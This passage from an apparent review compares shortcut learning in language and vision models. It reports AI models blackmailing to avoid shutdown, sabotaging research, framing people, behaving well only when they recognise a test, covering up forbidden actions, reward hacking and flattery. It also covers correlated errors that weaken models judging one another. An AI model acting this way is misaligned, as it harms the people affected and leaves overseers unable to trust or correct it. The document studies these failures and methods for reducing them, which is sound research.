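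A model can use a cue when little else is available without depending on it. When the nouns are missing, a negation may be the best remaining evidence, and a person who had to guess might use it too. The models got 93–98% of the new pairs without artifacts right when the pairs were complete. These pairs are easier than MultiNLI's, and usually only one volunteer checked each label, but the scores show that current models can do inference without the artifacts. BERT, by contrast, failed on HANS even though the sentences contained all the necessary information.

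### The car wash question

Current models make mistakes on some complete questions when an obvious cue points to the wrong answer. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a question that spread on social media in February 2026: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash.

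The researchers asked seven open models this question in six wordings, each with a distance of 100 metres. Six of the models favoured walking every time. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model favoured walking. In all seven, this preference declined with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount, although it should have determined the answer at every distance.

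A model could also get the question right through a different shortcut, such as always recommending driving. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by only a few words, so that an unstated requirement applies in one version and not in the other. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, does not need the car. They scored models by selectivity:

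selectivity = (rate of choosing the required option when the requirement applies) − (rate of choosing the same option when it does not)

A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, whichever option it favours. The table covers five of the ten models tested and the people who rated the scenarios.

| Observer | Chose the option when required | Chose it when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
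| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it would have ranked first instead of fourth if the test had left out the version of each scenario without the requirement. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters had agreed.

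The models still missed some requirements, mostly when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. In a separate test of 14 models, average accuracy was 62% on scenarios of this kind and 82–93% on other kinds. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading cue went from strong to medium to weak, which is further evidence that the cue caused the errors.

### Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

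The gains from BERT-base to BERT-large suggest that size helps, but later results are mixed. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) tested Llama models after fine-tuning them on text in which cues such as writing style predicted the label. The Llama models were more robust than smaller language models, but larger or newer Llama models were not reliably better than the others. The paper suggests that more capable models may pick up subtler cues and so be more vulnerable to subtle shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that larger models relied more on shortcuts than smaller ones when prompted, with or without worked examples.

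Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, taught a shortcut to three sizes of OLMo 2, a model pretrained on about 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned it on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, with a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. All three sizes completed over 90% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern. The models did almost as well when the researchers replaced key words with antonyms, but much worse when the researchers used the pattern of another type of fact.

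Some of these errors may not be real failures, because a model that follows the pattern may be completing a different fact. The sentences state only that two things are related, so after fine-tuning the pattern is one of the few clues to which relation is meant.

The table compares models of different sizes within the same family.

| Misleading cue | Models (parameters) | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
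| Artifacts left after removing nouns | OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion) | Kept 68% and 70% of performance on MultiNLI | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Short distance | Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion) | All four favoured walking | Li and colleagues |
| Short distance | GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) | The smaller favoured walking, the larger driving | Li and colleagues |
| Sentence pattern | OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | Accuracy fell by 51, 41 and 54 points with another pattern | Shaib and colleagues |
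| Writing style | Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion) | The larger was less robust on Yelp reviews | *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* |

The larger GPT-OSS model is the only clear improvement in the table, but it still responded to distance. Li and colleagues found that it only weakly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the need for the car was enough to change its answer to driving.

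The OLMo 3 comparison best isolates the effect of model size, because both models were trained on the same text. The larger model was 10 points more accurate on complete ANLI items, but the two kept almost the same share of their MultiNLI performance when nouns were removed. A model can therefore become better at inference without becoming less able to exploit artifacts.

These comparisons are only weak evidence against the artifact view, because it predicts that shortcuts shrink with broader training, not with larger models. The evidence on the amount of pretraining text is mixed. In the two 2020 studies, more text made models easier to steer away from shortcuts, but the RoBERTa-base model in both was trained on only about 30 billion words, about a hundredth of OLMo 2's training text. At a larger scale, *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* found that Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) was less robust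 than Llama 2 (7 billion) to cues from an author's style and from the concepts in a text, although it was trained on more and better text. The two Llama models also differ in architecture, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the text, but it suggests that the 2020 trend may not continue at the scale of current models.

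## Shortcuts introduced by fine-tuning and preference training

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on much narrower signals. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer people prefer when comparing two. It may also learn to satisfy an automatic grader, such as a program that checks a calculation or another language model that judges the answer. Several rules can earn the same score under each of these signals, which is also how image networks learn shortcuts.

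### Reward models

People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to predict their choices. A reward model is usually a pretrained language model that developers have adapted to output one number, the score *s*, for an answer to a prompt. It learns from pairs of answers, on the assumption that

probability that people choose answer 1 over answer 2 = σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

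where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

Here is an invented example in which raters have compared 100 pairs of answers:

| Pairs | Better answer | Raters' choice | Does "prefer the better" predict it? | Does "prefer the longer" predict it? |
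|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | The longer one | The longer one | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | The shorter one | The shorter one | Yes | No |
| 5 | The shorter one | The longer one | No | Yes |

Both rules predict 95 of the 100 choices. If they also separate the two answers by the same margin, their training penalties are equal, and more pairs of the same kind would not change that. But a language model trained against the reward model can pad an answer without improving it, which raises the reward only under the second rule.

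### Length, format and agreement with the user

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether real reward models rely on such cues. They studied five features: length, list format, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both answers in a pair were therefore rewrites, which made it hard to tell them apart by traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

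The four reward models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, chose the list 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance.

A strong preference is not always a shortcut, because people may share it. People preferred the lists about as often as the reward models did, and disagreement between the two was lowest for that feature. The reward models also favored agreement no more than people did. However, three general-purpose models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

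Some of these preferences probably come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight imbalance that the reward models amplified into a strong preference. Other data can produce opposite preferences. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that standard reward models for mathematical reasoning gave markedly lower scores to longer answers.

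Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterexamples. They added one of the five features to answers that raters had rejected, then trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The average conceals very different results:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
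|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 points |
| List format | +4.7 points |

The new pairs always penalised the feature, so the reward models learned to penalise lists even where people wanted them. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the two increases overcorrection. The gains are also somewhat uncertain because the training and test pairs came from the same kind of rewriting.

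### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A corrected reward model may still produce a worse language model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a public reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They used three values of λ, with four training runs for each.

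| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success. Because training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, the penalty must have made the answers worse. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the penalty discouraging hedging and to reward models favouring confident answers. A simpler possibility is that shorter answers leave less room to express doubt or work towards the right fact.

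Reward bias substitution occurs when training pressure moves from a cue that developers have suppressed to another cue correlated with it. Agreement with the user may also be such a cue. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could reward this kind of flattery. In their training runs, however, flattery did not change significantly.

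Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from such a collection can always show whether the correction removed a shortcut or replaced it with another, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The tuned language model produces answers outside the collection, and those answers depend on the model that training started from. Their proof constructs four starting models for which the scores on the fixed collection are identical but the outcomes differ. Testing the tuned model's own answers solves the problem only for the features that researchers measure.

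Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it. In five of them, answer quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of the five the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests. One of those two methods cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the new preference was stronger than the old one. This is the preference that matters, because a language model in training chooses among answers to the same prompt.

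*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models often shared the same errors. Image networks trained on the same photographs also share errors.

### Training on cases like the test

The same problem arises when developers try to teach a model good conduct instead of good style. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with unethical behavior in its Claude 4 models. In three fictional tests, the model acted on its own through tools such as email and had a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. In one test, it could avoid a shutdown by threatening to reveal an affair. In another, it could sabotage research, and in the third, it could frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the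 unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over the three tests.

Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 examples in which the assistant faced such a temptation and did not give in. Training on them lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used at the time worked even less well. The researchers think this reward model, too, was a poor judge of behaviour in these situations.

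They then generated the examples with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant's actions in the examples were as good as before, but it now discussed its values and why it would not cheat. Training on these examples reduced the rate to 3%.

In a third dataset, which was unlike the test, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and no goal of its own to protect. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act.

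| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good actions in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

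The advice data matched the best near-test data (cases resembling the test) with about 1/28 as much text. Models trained on the advice data also did better on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-test data did not reduce misconduct on such audits. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-test data. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on that data.

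The last row of the table shows that the advice data barely helped without the rewriting, so switching from actions to advice is not enough. The near-test data did not get the same rewriting, so their weaker audit results may reflect the quality of the answers as well as their similarity to the test.

### Training on documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training without demonstrations. They started from a pretrained model and trained it on text that Claude had written to resemble ordinary documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They then trained it on ordinary chat transcripts. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about the situations in the tests. Many of the stories showed ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the character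 was thinking.

Among models trained on different mixtures of documents, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had not merely learned to recite it. But larger collections of documents tended to improve both recall and behaviour, so this does not establish that knowing the constitution changed the behaviour. The improvement lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning, which improved behaviour further.

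Another experiment changed only the variety of the training data. Most of Anthropic's training to refuse harmful requests used plain conversations. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests the same but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never needed. With these additions, misconduct on the three tests fell faster during training. The effect was small but significant. It is good evidence for the artifact view because the additions made the training data more varied without making it much like the tests.

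All these results come from Anthropic's own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested a limited number of situations and do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

### Why evaluative concepts are hard to supervise

Evaluative concepts such as "honest", "harmful" and "better answer" take judgement to apply, and their instances need not look alike. A cow on a beach still has the shape of a cow, but blackmail over email and a falsified safety report have little in common on the surface, so examples of one are little help in recognising the other.

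Suppose a model trains on thousands of scenes in which an AI refuses to sabotage a rival. It could learn not to harm others for its own ends, or it could learn to turn down any conspicuous opportunity in a story about a rival system. Both rules produce the right action in every training scene. Adding written reasons to the scenes excludes many of the narrow rules, because the model has to predict the explanation as well as the action. Training on examples of advice excludes others, because the model cannot advise a power company about its safety procedures just by turning down an opportunity. This would explain the results in the table, although Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

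A model may also learn to recognise the test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored zero on Anthropic's misconduct tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Behaving well only when a situation looks like a test is a shortcut in the strict sense, because it works on every test but fails in real use.

The results since then are mixed. In December, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The judgement about poor generalization covers alignment training in general, so some methods may still carry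 over well. But it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, which suggests that Anthropic had not solved the problem in the meantime.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides contrary evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The search targeted several benchmarks at once for each failure, such as the three for privacy violations listed in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). This supervision was broader than usual, because a rule that fits only one benchmark would score poorly on the others. However, researchers already knew how to measure these failures,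 whereas Lindsey's concern extends to behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

### Losing a concept or not using it

When a tuned model follows a narrow rule, tuning may have erased the broader concept that the model learned in pretraining, or it may have left the concept intact without making the model's answers depend on it. If tuning erased the concept, changing the prompt should not bring it back, and relearning it should take a lot of data. If the concept is still there, a different prompt or a little well-chosen training could be enough to make the model use it.

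Several results favour the second explanation. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the model was already capable of the better behaviour, and the name partly determined whether it behaved that way. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". They had learned Claude's values without fully adopting them, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

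The advice data are more informative because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers that later improved it. The model could already reason the way its developers wanted when the relevant part of the constitution was in its context. Training on 3 million tokens taught it to do so without that text.

In a related experiment described in *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when asked to reflect on a conversation, without training it to be honest in the conversation itself. Its rate of dishonesty on a test of fabrication fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the internal patterns that the training had strengthened or added, the rate rose to 0.22. The improvement therefore depended on those patterns rather than on a new habit of giving particular answers. The experiment does not show whether the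 patterns existed before the training.

Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty may also have stopped a model from using knowledge it retained. Accuracy fell on open-ended questions but held steady on multiple-choice ones, as would happen if the model retained the facts but no longer produced them. However, the two tests cover different facts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The results from training on documents about the constitution are harder to explain as activating a concept the model already had. Blackmail kept declining as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, far more than a reminder should require, and Kutasov and colleagues describe the constitution as new knowledge for the model. Some of the improvement probably came from teaching the model a new concept.

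Their account of the original failure also differs from both explanations. Claude's early safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. They argue that in tests with tools, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, much of it from science fiction, about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. On this account, broad pretraining taught the bad behaviour and narrow tuning left it in place. This is a problem for the artifact view, because more text of the same kind would teach the behaviour again.

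It is unclear whether a reward model that prefers jargon does so because tuning damaged its representation of answer quality or only because its score does not use that representation. The drop in CLIP's shape bias after fine-tuning is ambiguous in the same way. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to look for the representation of answer quality or shape inside the same model before and after tuning.

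## Whether language models err on the same items as each other and as people

Studies of shortcuts in language models show which cues mislead them, but not whether different models fail on the same questions, or on questions that people also get wrong. Error consistency can measure this overlap for image classifiers, but it suits language models less well for two reasons.

Kappa does not account for which wrong answer each model gave, which is a serious loss of information in multiple-choice tests with up to ten options. It also uses only a model's top answer, although a language model gives every option a probability. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, the models are almost identical on that question, but their top answers differ.

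*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It keeps kappa's formula, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), but calculates both observed and expected agreement differently.

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. The result is then averaged over all questions. Expected agreement depends on *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂, the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option:

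expected = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

The last factor assumes that unrelated models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

In an invented example, two models answer two questions, each with options A to D, and A is correct both times. On each question, each model gives its top option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Both models' top option is A on question 1. On question 2, the first model's top option is B, and the second's is either B or C.

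| | Second model favours B | Second model favours C |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on question 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement on question 2 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Observed agreement | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Expected agreement | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CAPA | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Error consistency | 1 | 1 |

Error consistency is perfect in both columns, while CAPA differs between them. But CAPA rises with the models' confidence as well as their similarity. It is only 0.33 in the first column, where the models are identical, because two models that spread their probability over several answers would often differ if each sampled an answer. If each model put all its probability on its top answer, CAPA would be 1 in the first column and 0.25 in the second.

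### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models from a public leaderboard. They used 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering 14 subjects, and 23 reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. This kept the accuracies in each comparison fairly close, which matters because, as Klein and colleagues point out, their warnings about error consistency also apply to CAPA.

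Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, in all 14 subjects and in most reasoning tasks. The models' growing confidence cannot fully explain this, because similarity also rose when the researchers used only each model's top answer.

The rise was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with similar accuracy, CAPA between Falcon3 and two other developers' models rose from 0.02–0.04 before this tuning to 0.16–0.17 after it. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers tune their models on similar data. But they also found that tuned models were overconfident, which raises CAPA by itself.

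Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs of models did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

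More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation above average accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On the first leaderboard, the two effects were closer, at about 5 and 7 points.

Two papers from 2026 find similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* examines models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42,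 about the same as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones was 0.07.

Shared errors make models less useful as checks on one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

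### Hard questions and tempting answers

Two models may miss the same question just because it is hard, or choose the same wrong answer because it is nearly right. CAPA does not correct for either effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalyses data from two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement between language models, and sometimes reversed it. However, the difficulty estimates came from the language models' answers. If all the language models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the correction will remove the agreement that the weakness causes, which is what researchers want to measure.

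Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting answers instead. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. Agreement remained above chance, with an average corrected score of 0.17 for pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for pairs with the least similar. The correction still uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model could explain some of the remaining agreement.

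Human answers would give a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the models.

### Reasoning errors in models and people

A good comparison would test several models and several people on the same items, then use the same measure for agreement between models, between people, and between models and people. Few studies of reasoning or moral judgement do all of this.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the best study on reasoning, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models questions about everyday cause and effect. In one question, coffee is on a table when someone turns on the stove, and participants say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People got this right 79% of the time, but less than 1% of the time when the researchers replaced the coffee with stew.

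People averaged 71%. The model that best matched them, Gemma 4 12B, averaged 61% and did poorly on much the same types of question, with a correlation of 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and format. Within 15 of these combinations, its answers matched individual participants' answers as well as participants' answers matched one another. Gemma was the best match of 46 models, though, so some of this agreement may be luck.

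Random slips do not explain the human errors, because when Studdiford and Lupyan showed questions twice to a second group of 70 people, accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. They also disabled components inside the models to find the cause of the match with people. Disabling those that responded most to irrelevant details, such as whether the food was coffee or stew, reduced the match more than disabling those that responded to the structure of the problem. This is stronger evidence of a shared strategy than matching errors alone, although nobody can run the same test on people.

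The answers of the most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), predicted people's answers less well. As in vision, high accuracy by itself limits how closely a model's answers can match people's.

Other comparisons lack a human ceiling. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 questions about the best explanation for an event. The share of models that got a question right had a correlation of 0.67 with human accuracy. People scored 82.5% on the questions DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it missed. But *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports a poor match between how hard exam questions were for 21 models and how hard they were for students. Most of the questions were so easy for the models that they revealed little about the models' errors.

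*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that the probabilities models gave to wrong multiple-choice options correlated moderately with how often students chose them. Small models matched students about as well as large ones did.

### Judgements without a correct answer

Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so researchers compare judgements instead of errors. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the leading models had a kappa of about 0.85 with the majority of human annotators, while agreement among the annotators was 0.755. These models also agreed with one another more closely than the annotators did, but models and people often gave different moral reasons for the same judgement.

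A majority is easier to match than an individual, so the 0.85 does not mean that models agree with people better than people agree with each other. The silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi shows the size of this effect. The best models scored 0.54–0.59 against a panel of ten people, higher than the average of 0.49 between two people, but the most typical person scored 0.62 against the same panel.

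Agreement also depends on the dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that agreement between models and people was at most 0.65, and that some of the models that agreed most were overconfident on questions that divided people.

The comparison that comes closest to the ideal design concerns neither reasoning nor morality. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models to choose the most important fifth of the sentences in 120 web documents. They compared these choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. Their measure is

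excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected to be shared) / sentences chosen

where the expected number allows for the position and length of the chosen sentences.

| Pair | 2024 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.056 | 0.178 |
| A model and a reader | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Two readers | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The newer models agree with readers about as well as readers agree with one another. But the models agree with one another more than four times as much, so they must share something that readers do not. When people disagree this much, matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that a model uses a humanlike strategy.

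Some of the gap comes from the method. The models all received the same instruction, while readers received none. The researchers also kept each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they instead selected randomly from two leading models' choices, agreement between those models fell from 0.203 to 0.122, still three times the agreement between readers.

Vision networks make errors that resemble one another's more than people's. There is good evidence that language models do the same when choosing sentences, and suggestive evidence that they do so in moral judgement. The contrast is less clear on reasoning, where Studdiford and Lupyan found that models made similar errors to one another and to people.

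### Why models share errors

Language models may err on the same items because they share training data, since developers draw on much of the same web text and often tune on similar examples. The effect of having the same developer and the rise in CAPA after instruction tuning are both consistent with this explanation. Architecture seems to matter less, though the evidence is mixed. Before tuning, Falcon3's transformer was more similar to Falcon3's Mamba model, which has a different architecture (0.06), than to other developers' transformers (0.02–0.04). After tuning, it was less similar to the Mamba model (0.11) than to the other transformers (0.16–0.17). None of these studies trained models that differed only in their data.

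Models may also share shortcuts, some of which people share too. In the stove questions, people and models both often seem to follow the association between a stove and warm food. People mostly avoid the shortcut in the car wash question. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on similar questions and found that which models failed together depended on their capability and how their developers had trained them. A simpler shortcut, preferring certain answer letters, explains little. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found such a preference across 24 models, but it came mostly from one very small model.

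Faulty answer keys could make models appear to share errors even if they have no weakness in common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ten-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that two models' real mistakes are random and independent. If both models know 60% of the answers, they give the same answer on 18% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If both know 95%, the figure is 88%, because on most of those questions both models gave the correct answer and the key rejected it. With a perfect key, it would be 11% in both cases. Faulty keys could therefore explain some of the rise in shared errors as models become more capable.

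They could also explain why many models sometimes all miss the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all missed the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than their average error correlation predicts. Very hard questions would also cause all the models to fail together.

An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that faulty answer keys are not the main cause of shared errors among small models. The models had to give rough numerical estimates, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Small models make many real mistakes, so this result may not hold for the strongest models.

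Forecasting questions largely avoid the problem because their answers come from later events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 such questions, and cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. However, the human figure comes from different questions, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

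## Arguments for carrying each lesson from vision to language

We can draw conclusions about language models from image models only if the two learn in similar ways. The artifact view and the persistence view also both depend on claims about vision, which vision scientists have disputed in a debate over whether neural networks are good models of human sight.

### The dispute over models of human vision

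In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2023) argue that networks are poor models of how people recognise objects, even though they predict human errors and brain activity better than other models. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score average over images that differ in many ways, so a high score does not show which features produced it. A model can also predict a system that works differently, just as a digital clock can perfectly predict a mechanical one. Bowers and colleagues prefer controlled experiments that change one property of the images to test a specific hypothesis, as the cue-conflict experiment did.

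Similarity scores can be misleading. In one study, researchers trained a network on photographs that each contained a small patch of pixels, whose position gave away the category. The network learned to classify by the patches. Yet for some placements of the patches, its internal representations matched recordings from monkeys' visual cortex as closely as those of a network trained on ordinary photographs did. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the general principle that data support a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. By that standard, a rise in error consistency is weak evidence that a network has learned the features humans use, unless a network using other features would have scored lower.

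*Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, 2023) agrees that important differences remain, but calls any such difference "a snapshot in time", citing a decade of progress on distorted images, shape bias and error consistency. A longer review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023), judges networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of human object recognition.

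Other respondents blame the training. Hermann, Nayebi and colleagues (2023) argue in *For Human-Like Models, Train on Human-Like Tasks* that a fair assessment requires more humanlike training tasks. Summerfield and Thompson (2023) want tasks closer to those that vision evolved to solve, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions. A group that includes Schrimpf, one of the researchers behind Brain-Score, complains that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering alternatives.

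Several of these critics took the article as a call to abandon neural networks. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny this in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, pointing out that the first approach they recommended was to keep modifying such networks. But they consider it "far from certain" that the right tasks and data would make networks converge on human solutions. The two sides therefore disagree less about existing networks than about how closely networks will match human vision with better training. Proving either side right would not settle whether shortcuts persist, because a network could be a poor model of human vision and still be reliable.

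### The artifact argument

The argument that language models should have fewer shortcuts rests on three premises:

1. Visual shortcuts came mainly from narrow supervision.
2. Broader training reduced them.
3. Language models learn from very broad data.

If all three are true, a language model's concept of honesty, say, should depend less on shortcuts than an ImageNet network's concept of a cow.

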